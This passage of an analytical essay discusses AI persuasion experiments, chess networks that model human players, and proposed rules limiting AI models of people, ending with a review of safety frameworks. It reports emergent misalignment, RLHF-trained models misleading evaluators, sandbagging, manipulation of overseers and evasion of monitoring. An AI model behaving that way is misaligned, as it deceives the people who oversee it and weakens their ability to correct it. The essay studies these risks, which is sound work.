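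The coached debaters could practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement was not statistically significant. They matched the AI only when the team held its messages to roughly human length and speed. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly, while an elite debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Under the limits, the AI's checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

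The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion across the 13 groups in these experiments. That doesn't prove that the facts themselves persuaded people, because the limits on the AI changed the speed and length of its messages as well as the number of claims, and long, rapid messages may leave people less time to think of objections. At the earlier estimate of 0.3 points per claim, dropping 25 claims would have reduced persuasion by 7.5 points, but the actual loss was 4.2, so each additional claim probably adds less than the one before.

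In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with the AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. This time the AI had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve.

When the team surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The participants were paid to take part, and none of them knew their persuader. A friend or doctor who knows the listener well might do better than any of the human persuaders tested.

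### Why knowing one listener may add little

Fitting arguments to individuals pays off only if different people respond best to different arguments. Let *e*<sub>*im*</sub> be the change in person *i*'s opinion after argument *m*. A persuader who knows nothing about individuals does best with the argument that has the highest average effect, and one who knows everything picks the best argument for each person. The gain from that knowledge is

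$$G=\mathbb{E}_i\left[\max_m e_{im}\right]-\max_m\mathbb{E}_i\left[e_{im}\right]$$

Suppose a factual argument moves everyone by 10 points, while a personal story moves half the audience by 12 and the other half by 4. Facts are the better choice for a mixed audience. A persuader who could tell the two halves apart would average 11, so *G* is only 1 point. If the persuader had started with a dull argument worth 6 points, finding the good factual one would have added 4. (These numbers are invented.)

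Setting a chess trap is different, because a trap that beats one opponent can backfire against another. In the earlier example, telling the two kinds of opponent apart was worth twice as much as modeling the average player. A list of relevant facts seldom backfires. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's advantage held for all ten policies and was significant in 45 of the 49 listener groups examined. This is only indirect evidence that *G* is small, because the experiments compared AI with people, not one argument with another.

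A detailed model of the individual may therefore matter less than fluent argument, at least for changing a stranger's political opinion in one conversation. Knowledge of people in general still matters. The reward model learned what tends to convince people from records of persuasion, which a chess-only network isn't trained on. It increased the open models' persuasiveness about five times as much as personal data did on average. Personal data may matter more for influence that doesn't depend on argument, such as the timing of rewards in the experiments by Dezfouli and colleagues.

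### Two predictors with similar scores

A model's score for predicting chess moves doesn't measure its ability to persuade. GPT-3.5 matched 53.7% of human moves on the test set for Allie, a network built for chess, scoring between Maia-2 and Allie. Zhang and colleagues also compared special kinds of move, and GPT-3.5 and Allie were still close. GPT-3.5 matched 72.4% of castling moves and 71.4% of en passant captures, while Allie matched 74.3% and 70.4%.

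GPT-3.5 continues a chess game in the same way that it continues a letter or an argument, and its chat version was one of the persuaders in the 2025 political experiments. Maia-3 can't take a sentence as input. Its move-matching accuracy is 3.4 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5's, but that doesn't show that it knows more about people.

A model's chess score and its knowledge of people can also change separately. A developer could have GPT-4o use Maia-3 for chess positions, which would raise its score sharply without improving its skill at political argument. Zhang and colleagues could not test GPT-4 with the method they used for GPT-3.5, because that method requires a model that continues the text of a game, and OpenAI's newer models are designed for conversation. A more persuasive model can therefore have no chess score. Comparing two predictors' knowledge of people in general requires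 testing them on something other than chess.

Calling Allie "chess-only" needs some qualification. Zhang and colleagues started its training from the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and replaced only the parts that represented words. They then trained it on 6.6 billion moves and other game symbols, going through the data about 40 times. The middle layers may retain some of what GPT-2 learned about people, but Allie cannot express it in words.

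### When narrow training changes a model broadly

Training a language model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on tasks that seem unrelated. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers requests for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the new model gave alarming answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for the same insecure code for a security class. The model had apparently picked up what the code implied about its author.

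Edward Turner and colleagues later produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice or risky financial advice, including models as small as half a billion parameters, not much larger than Allie. A team at OpenAI traced much of the effect to a pattern of internal activity it called a toxic persona, and found that training on a few hundred good examples reversed most of the change.

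One way to understand these results is that a general model has learned to write like many kinds of author. If *z* stands for the kind of author and *c* for the text so far, its prediction for the next words *x* is roughly

$$p(x\mid c)=\sum_z p(z\mid c)\,p(x\mid c,z)$$

This has the same form as the sum over skill levels that explained why Karvonen's network estimates the players' skill. Training on deceptive code gives more weight to deceptive authors, who have opinions on many subjects besides code.

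In a network trained only on chess, *z* can represent only differences that show in the moves, such as skill or a preference for attacking. Further training can shift these traits, and the shift will carry over to new positions, as Karvonen's skill vector did when he applied it to boards reached by random moves. It cannot carry over to honesty or politics, because nothing in the network corresponds to them.

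A general model, unlike one trained only on chess, already associates beginners with carelessness and pressure with panic. Training it further on human games, blunders included, might strengthen those associations in other subjects, or make the model itself more careless. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by training a language model on the games of weak players and checking whether its answers about other subjects get worse. The closest evidence is Centaur's advantage over plain Llama on unfamiliar tasks, but those tasks were much closer to Centaur's training data than politics is to chess.

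### From a person's games to the rest of their behavior

Whether a person's chess predicts their other behavior depends on people, so a better network can't settle it. No published study seems to have tested whether a player embedding learned from someone's chess predicts anything else they do. *Amadeus* cites two studies of individuals beyond chess that come close. Omi and colleagues' style vectors are evidence that the method works in both chess and Rocket League, but not that a person's vector carries over from one game to the other. Park and colleagues tested their simulated people on personality measures and economic games, but built them from interviews and surveys in which people described themselves.

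Researchers have tested cruder versions of the idea. In 2011 Nick Yee and colleagues compared the game records of about a thousand World of Warcraft players with their answers to a personality questionnaire and found many correlations, mostly small. World of Warcraft lets people choose whether to help others, explore or fight, so it leaves more room for personality than chess does. A 2016 review by Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues found that chess skill correlates at about 0.24 with several measures of cognitive ability, so it accounts for about 6% of the variation. A player's rating alone provides that information.

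A direct test would be fairly cheap. Maia4All can produce a player's embedding from about 20 games, and volunteers could link their Lichess accounts to a questionnaire or a persuasion experiment. Researchers would need about 800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1, since the number required for a correlation of *r* is roughly (2.8/*r*)<sup>2</sup>. They would also have to check that the embedding improves predictions beyond those based on rating and age, because the embeddings seem to mostly reflect playing strength.

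The persuasion experiments suggest that the benefit would be small even if the test succeeded. Models given a listener's own explanation of their political view gained less than a point from it, and a guess at the same person's character from their chess games would presumably help less. This applies only to persuasion through conversation. But chess records show when a person gets careless, for example how much worse they play with ten seconds left, and someone who wanted to rush them into a bad decision might find that more useful than knowing their opinions. It is also untested whether people who blunder in time trouble decide badly under pressure away from the board.

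## Which capacities a rule against human models has to exclude

Harm requires a combination of capacities. A chess network could predict exactly how careless a player gets with ten seconds left on the clock, for example, and still have no way to rush them. Kumar and Garrabrant's definition of a human model covers only one of these capacities, imitation, while each of their concerns depends on something more specific. A rule that excludes the wrong capacity could ban Maia and permit programs that are far better at exploiting people.

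### What each concern depends on

The worry about audits depends on a system being able to predict what an evaluator will approve. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam. A student's score reflects how well they know the material if they studied it. If they practiced on past papers instead, they may score just as well, but the score becomes a worse measure of what they know as it rises.

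An audit can fail this way even if the system has no plans and no wish to deceive anyone, as long as training favors outputs that people approve of. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward answers that people rate highly. After training, the models were better at convincing people who had only a few minutes to check an answer, but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often, by 24% on questions about long texts and 18% on programming problems.

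To manipulate an overseer, a system has to predict how the overseer will respond to a message or an action, it needs a channel to reach them, and its objective has to reward the result in some way. A system that can't make the prediction can still influence people, but without knowing what effect it will have. Planning isn't necessary, but it makes manipulation more dangerous, because a system that plans can hide something now to gain from it later.

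Kumar and Garrabrant list a wrongly encoded objective and extortion as separate risks, but both require the system to have information about the overseers' values and to pursue those values. A library holds a great deal of information about human values, but nobody can extort it by threatening those values, because it doesn't pursue them.

The worry about unexpected agents depends on the predictor itself doing some planning. Predicting somebody who plans well may require working out what a good plan would be. Chess gives a mild example, since enlarging Maia-3 improved its predictions most for strong players, whose moves a network can hardly predict without doing some of the same calculations. Whatever planning it learns this way is limited to chess, though.

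Whether mind crime occurs depends on how detailed a simulation is, and a ban on human data addresses this concern less well than any of the others. In his Arbital page, Yudkowsky wanted to prevent, among other things, suffering beings inside the AI's own processing, and these need not resemble anyone in the training data.

The table compares five systems on these seven capacities. The error-seeking program is the kind that Hamade and colleagues built, and the language model is one like GPT-3.5, which also predicts chess moves.

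| Capacity | Self-play engine | Population move predictor | Model of one named player | Predictor with error-seeking search | General language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts what an evaluator will approve | No | Chess moves only | One player's moves only | Chess moves only | Yes, on most subjects |
| Predicts how a person will respond | No, assumes strong replies | Next move only | Next move, for one person | Next move only | Yes, to words and actions |
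| Has a channel to the person | Moves, when it plays | None, unless someone lets it play | None, unless someone lets it play | Moves | Conversation, often with many people |
| Has an objective that rewards influence | No | No | No | Yes | Partly, if it trained on approval |
| Plans | Yes, on the board | Little | Little | Yes, on the board | Yes, on many subjects |
| Knows the overseers' values | No | No | No | No | Yes |
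| Simulates a person in detail | No | No | No | No | Unclear |

These entries are judgments, and the last column depends a lot on the language model, but the pattern is fairly clear. Replacing a self-play engine with Maia adds predictions about people but removes most of the planning, and neither program gains anything by influencing anyone. A model of one named player looks just like Maia on the five concerns, but it also raises privacy and impersonation problems that none of the five covers.

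The error-seeking program has no information about people that Maia lacks, but it is the only chess program in the table that meets every requirement for manipulation, though only within a chess game. The language model has at least some of nearly every capacity in the table, and its skill at predicting chess moves contributes almost nothing to any of them. So a rule that separates the self-play engine from Maia separates the two systems that differ least in danger.

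### Rules about what a system may learn

#### No human data

The simplest rule forbids human data altogether. An inspector can check compliance from a list of the training data, without understanding the network. The self-play engine would pass and the other four systems would fail.

Odds chess shows the rule's main fault. A developer could take an engine trained only by self-play and add Joshi's search, which accounts for an opponent's mistakes without using any records of human play. The combined engine would satisfy the rule and still choose moves based on the mistakes it expects its opponent to make.

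The rule also restricts what developers can build, though perhaps less than one might think. Kumar and Garrabrant note that technical results from methods such as debate may carry over to a setting without human models if a purely algorithmic system supplies the feedback that people would otherwise give. Chess has such a source of feedback because the rules settle who has won, but most useful work has none. In the conversation that Bensinger transcribed, Shah noted that developers could run debate or IDA on results alone, without people judging how the system reached them. He said this would be something like AlphaZero and that he would be pretty unexcited about it.

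#### Hiding information about humans

A system can also learn about people from data that isn't obviously about them, which was one of Christiano's reasons for doubting his 2021 idea of hiding information about humans from an AI. An AI that knew nothing about humans couldn't answer questions by reusing an existing model of them, but training it to answer questions could still teach it to translate from its own picture of the world into a human's.

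A self-play engine that had never seen a human game could still learn about human players if it were trained as a chess coach. If developers rewarded it for explaining its moves in ways that players found helpful, it would soon learn which threats people overlook, since players need those pointed out.

A discussion under the post described how developers might enforce a model's ignorance of people instead of assuming it. While the model trains, an adversary tries to extract facts about people from the model's internal states, and training pushes the model toward states from which the adversary can't extract them. The adversary mustn't already know those facts, or its success wouldn't show that the model contains them. Developers could keep the adversary from learning them on its own by limiting its time or computing power, but then the model might store the information in a form the adversary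 is too weak to read.

In Karvonen's chess experiments, a probe could often tell strong players from weak ones even on an untrained network. An adversary could therefore extract facts about the players from a network that had learned nothing about anyone. To pass a test that rules out such extraction, a network would have to erase information, which is a much stronger requirement than not having learned about people.

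Christiano granted that hiding information defeats the particular arguments that had made honest answers look hard to get. He had sometimes hoped instead to involve other machine learning systems in the training process, making it too complex for an AI to game. He compared this to relying on a secret key rather than a secret encryption method. An AI could then know a great deal about people and still be unable to predict its overseers well enough to fool them.

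#### Whitelists

A whitelist of permitted models could let Maia through, but it would be much more complicated to build. On Arbital, Yudkowsky sketched two kinds of design. In the first, a cleanly built AI, possibly one that rewrites itself, could detect when a problem was about to become a problem about minds and hand it to an approved kind of model. In the second, developers could use known algorithms that don't improve themselves and shape the system so that it never becomes much good at modeling people. They would then mainly have to stop it from creating human models elsewhere. He also considered an exception for the programmers, whose intentions the AI might model in more detail, as long as the model wasn't good enough for the AI to manipulate them.

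The hard part is recognizing which computations the rule forbids. To rule out mind crime, the AI would need what Yudkowsky calls a nonperson predicate, a test that certifies that a computation is not a person. The test has to resist loopholes while passing enough harmless computations that the AI can still think. The restriction also has to survive if the AI rewrites itself, but an AI that cares about accurate predictions would have some reason to drop a rule that makes its predictions worse.

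A rule against human models could handle chess programs with a whitelist that permits any component whose only output is a probability for each legal move. An inspector could check this by looking at the output layer. But GPT-3.5 has no such component. It predicts chess moves with the same network that produces all its other text, so a whitelist can't permit the chess and forbid the rest. Whitelists suit systems built from separate parts, and the most capable current systems mostly aren't built that way.

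### Rules about channels and objectives

Developers can also leave a system's knowledge alone and limit what it does with that knowledge. For a program that sets traps, we can write down exactly what such a rule forbids. As in the earlier calculation, *p*(*r* | *a*) is the probability of reply *r* to move *a*, and *w*(*a*, *r*) is the program's chance of winning afterwards. If *r*\* is the reply that leaves the program worst off, the expected score splits into two parts:

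$$V(a)=w(a,r^*)+\sum_r p(r\mid a)\,\bigl[w(a,r)-w(a,r^*)\bigr]$$

The first term is what the move is worth against perfect defense. The sum is the expected gain from the opponent's mistakes, and it can't be negative. The trap in the earlier example was worth 0.48 against perfect defense, plus 0.168 against an opponent who errs 40% of the time. If a rule forbids the program from counting the 0.168, the program plays the sound move, worth 0.56, however well it predicts the opponent. A practice program could keep the predictor but subtract the sum, which steers the student away from positions where they are likely to make mistakes.

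The rule has a price, because at queen odds it would leave a program with almost nothing to choose by.

This works in chess because an engine can find *r*\* without consulting anyone, but no engine can do the same for political opinions. To apply the rule to a language model, someone would have to know what a listener would conclude after thinking the matter through properly, and compare that with what the model expects the listener to conclude. Noggle's account of manipulation depends on this kind of ideal, and people who disagree about politics tend to disagree about the ideal too.

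Objectives are also easier to inspect in a search than in a network. Anyone can read the formula that Hamade and colleagues' agent maximizes, but an inspector has to infer a language model's goals from its behavior. Training on approval can also reward influence without anybody intending it, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiments. In 2021, Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh described a similar danger they called user tampering, in which a recommendation system that learns to keep people engaged over the long run may do so by changing what they like.

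A limit on channels is easier to check, and information theory gives a rough way to compare channels. A choice among 35 legal moves conveys at most 5.1 bits, so 40 moves convey at most about 205. In the experiment with champion debaters, the AI persuader wrote 294 words per message when nobody limited its length. By Claude Shannon's estimate of about one bit per letter, that is roughly 1,400 bits, about seven times the maximum for 40 chess moves.

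This measure is a poor guide to harm, even though it makes a chess program look fairly safe. The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues built could place a reward on either square, both or neither, which is at most 2 bits per round and 200 over the whole task. That is about the same as one game of chess, but it was enough to steer people toward the adversary's target. A system can influence people through a very narrow channel if it controls the consequences of their choices. A rule on channels would therefore have to cover such control as well as words.

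### One line or a scale

Kumar and Garrabrant advise modeling people very well or not at all, which makes the choice what they call a "configuration bit", a setting that is either on or off. The trouble with a compromise is presumably that a mediocre model of people may be good enough to predict what they will approve of, but not to identify what they really want.

Garrabrant's doubts about seeing inside a network are another reason to prefer a sharp rule, because an inspector wouldn't have to work out the purpose of each piece of reasoning about people.

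Another argument for a strict rule is that systems learn about humans through the tasks they are given. A system that designs transit will learn a little about passengers under any rule. If some human modeling is allowed, it is hard to tell the permitted knowledge from what the system gathered by itself, whereas under a ban anything beyond a trace is a warning. But this also means the limit can't be exactly zero, so somebody still has to decide how much counts as a trace.

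Shah thought it was a mistake to treat the question as binary. An AI needs some information about human preferences before it can do anything people want, so a useful system never quite scores 0 on his scale from 0 to 10. He also suspected that good reasoning is messy and that there is no sharp boundary between reasoning well and knowing what humans want, though he warned that he was stating this more confidently than he believed it. If he is right, developers should reduce the risk step by step and not wait for a clean distinction.

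#### Narrow simulation

A reader of the transcript, annxhe, suggested a middle way called "narrow simulation", in which the AI would model people only within a deliberate limit. It might understand social thinking no better than a five-year-old but solve physical problems of any complexity. Or it might understand one culture well and another badly, and be prevented from adapting. The reader thought one could show that an agent's abilities are bounded by showing that a more powerful agent can simulate it but not vice versa.

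The original Maia networks are narrow simulations in this sense, since each learned from players in a single band of 100 rating points. But on players rated 1100, the network trained on 1900-rated players was only about five percentage points less accurate than the network trained on the 1100-rated players themselves. Training on one group thus captured most of what the networks could learn about a very different group. A model of one culture may similarly capture a good deal about another, because people in both behave alike in so many ways.

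The results for exploitation are a little more encouraging. Hamade and colleagues' agents did worse when the weak player differed from the one they had planned for, although at least one of them still usually won. A narrow model of humans makes an AI worse at exploiting people the model doesn't fit, but doesn't prevent it from doing so. It also doesn't protect the people the model does fit, so an AI that understood only the minds of children aged five or younger would still be a danger to those children.

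The proposed proof also has a problem, because a more powerful system can't necessarily simulate a weaker one. Leela is far stronger than any Maia network, but it can't reproduce Maia's mistakes. Any such proof would have to directly compare what the agents can simulate.

#### Who would enforce it

Another commenter, PoignardAzur, objected that Garrabrant and Shah had left out financial incentives. PoignardAzur argued that companies will use whatever gives the best results fastest and most cheaply, and that the differences between training methods are so technical that any regulator would struggle to write specific rules about them. Shah replied that he and Garrabrant both knew about these incentives and probably roughly agreed on their strength.

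This favors rules that outsiders can check easily, and a sharp line is usually easier to check than a position on a scale. But a sharp rule doesn't have to be about human data. "No program may choose its actions based on how much human error it predicts" is just as clear, at least for programs whose search anyone can read. It would prohibit the error-seeking program and allow Maia.

### How current frameworks draw the line

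The companies and the European Union have mostly set thresholds on what a model can do, without limiting what it may know. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September, in the third version of its safety framework. Under version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), published in April and now current, a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this would reasonably result in additional harm at a severe scale. Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI.

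Google labels the threshold exploratory and gives no number for "substantially". It has added a lower level that triggers precautions earlier for chemical and biological weapons, but not for manipulation. Google recommends the same security for a model at this threshold as for one that greatly helps with cyberattacks. It argues against more burdensome measures on the grounds that manipulation causes harm slowly and society can defend itself.

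The threshold also covers only part of what Kumar and Garrabrant feared. Google classes harmful manipulation as misuse, in which a person uses the model against other people. A model that outwits its own overseers falls under a separate level for stealth and situational awareness, which concerns whether it can get around basic oversight. Google defines both levels by what the model can do, not by how much it knows about people.

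To measure manipulation, Google DeepMind (2026) randomly assigned participants to a condition with no AI, an AI without explicit instructions to steer them, or an AI with such instructions. The researchers recorded participants' attitudes before and after, and what they did. They measured both efficacy (how well the manipulation works) and propensity (how often a model attempts it). This distinction roughly matches the one in the table between predicting how people will respond and having an objective that rewards influence.

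Thresholds of this kind have two weaknesses. First, a measurement applies only to the system as tested, and someone can add parts later, such as the predictor that made a small model much more persuasive in the political experiments. Google tries to allow for this by testing models with additional tools. Second, as in the audit problem, a model that can predict its evaluators may be able to perform badly on their tests on purpose. OpenAI lists this behavior, called sandbagging, as a research subject, but not yet as a category it tracks.

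*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of GovAI, an AI governance research organization, praises the new lower levels but objects that the framework still relies on Google's own judgment. The framework doesn't specify when outside experts would take part, what information they would receive or who could block a release.

OpenAI, by contrast, has stopped tracking persuasion as a category of risk. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked it as one of four categories, each with a scale from low to critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories and covers only risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, which OpenAI said persuasion did not meet. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion by other means, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigns and investigating misuse.

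The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this argument entirely unpersuasive in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as an issue for society and regulators, or folding it into its existing guidelines. The framework may change again. OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026 after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

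OpenAI does address manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet its legal duties. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and defines it as the strategic distortion of human behavior, including election interference and campaigns to manipulate public opinion. The other three risks each have three capability tiers, but manipulation has none, and OpenAI writes that it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess it. OpenAI prefers watching for influence operations after release to testing models beforehand. This is closer to monitoring how models are used than to measuring what they can do. It could catch a campaign aimed at voters, but it is less clear that it would catch a model that manipulates the staff who supervise it before release, although OpenAI's tiers for loss of control do cover models that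 evade monitoring.

OpenAI also has something like a rule about objectives in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI reorganized this document in late October 2026 around five values. One is human agency, meaning that models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz judged the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice.

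Companies that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety and security chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted, must always assess the risk of harmful manipulation. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists the other three mandatory risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; and cyberattacks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that companies must also write scenarios of how each risk could arise in the real world. OpenAI uses its governance framework as its public summary under the code, so its undeveloped approach to manipulation is also its response to the EU for now.

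Signing the code is voluntary, and its safety chapter is for providers of the most advanced models, according to the chairs' statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the code covers only general-purpose models, which must display significant generality and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Maia does not meet that definition, however well it predicts people, and neither do the other three chess programs in the table. The code, like the companies' frameworks, therefore separates the chess programs from the general language model.

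That placement makes sense for manipulation through conversation, but it leaves out narrow systems that steer people by other means. An adversary like the one Dezfouli and colleagues built would be too specialized for any of these frameworks. The EU's AI Act has a separate ban, in force since February 2025, that applies to AI systems of any size. It forbids purposefully manipulative techniques that distort a person's behavior and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to, as well as harmful exploitation of people's age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban could well cover a company that used such an adversary to draw people into ruinous debts, but it would not cover a chess program that wins an opponent's queen.
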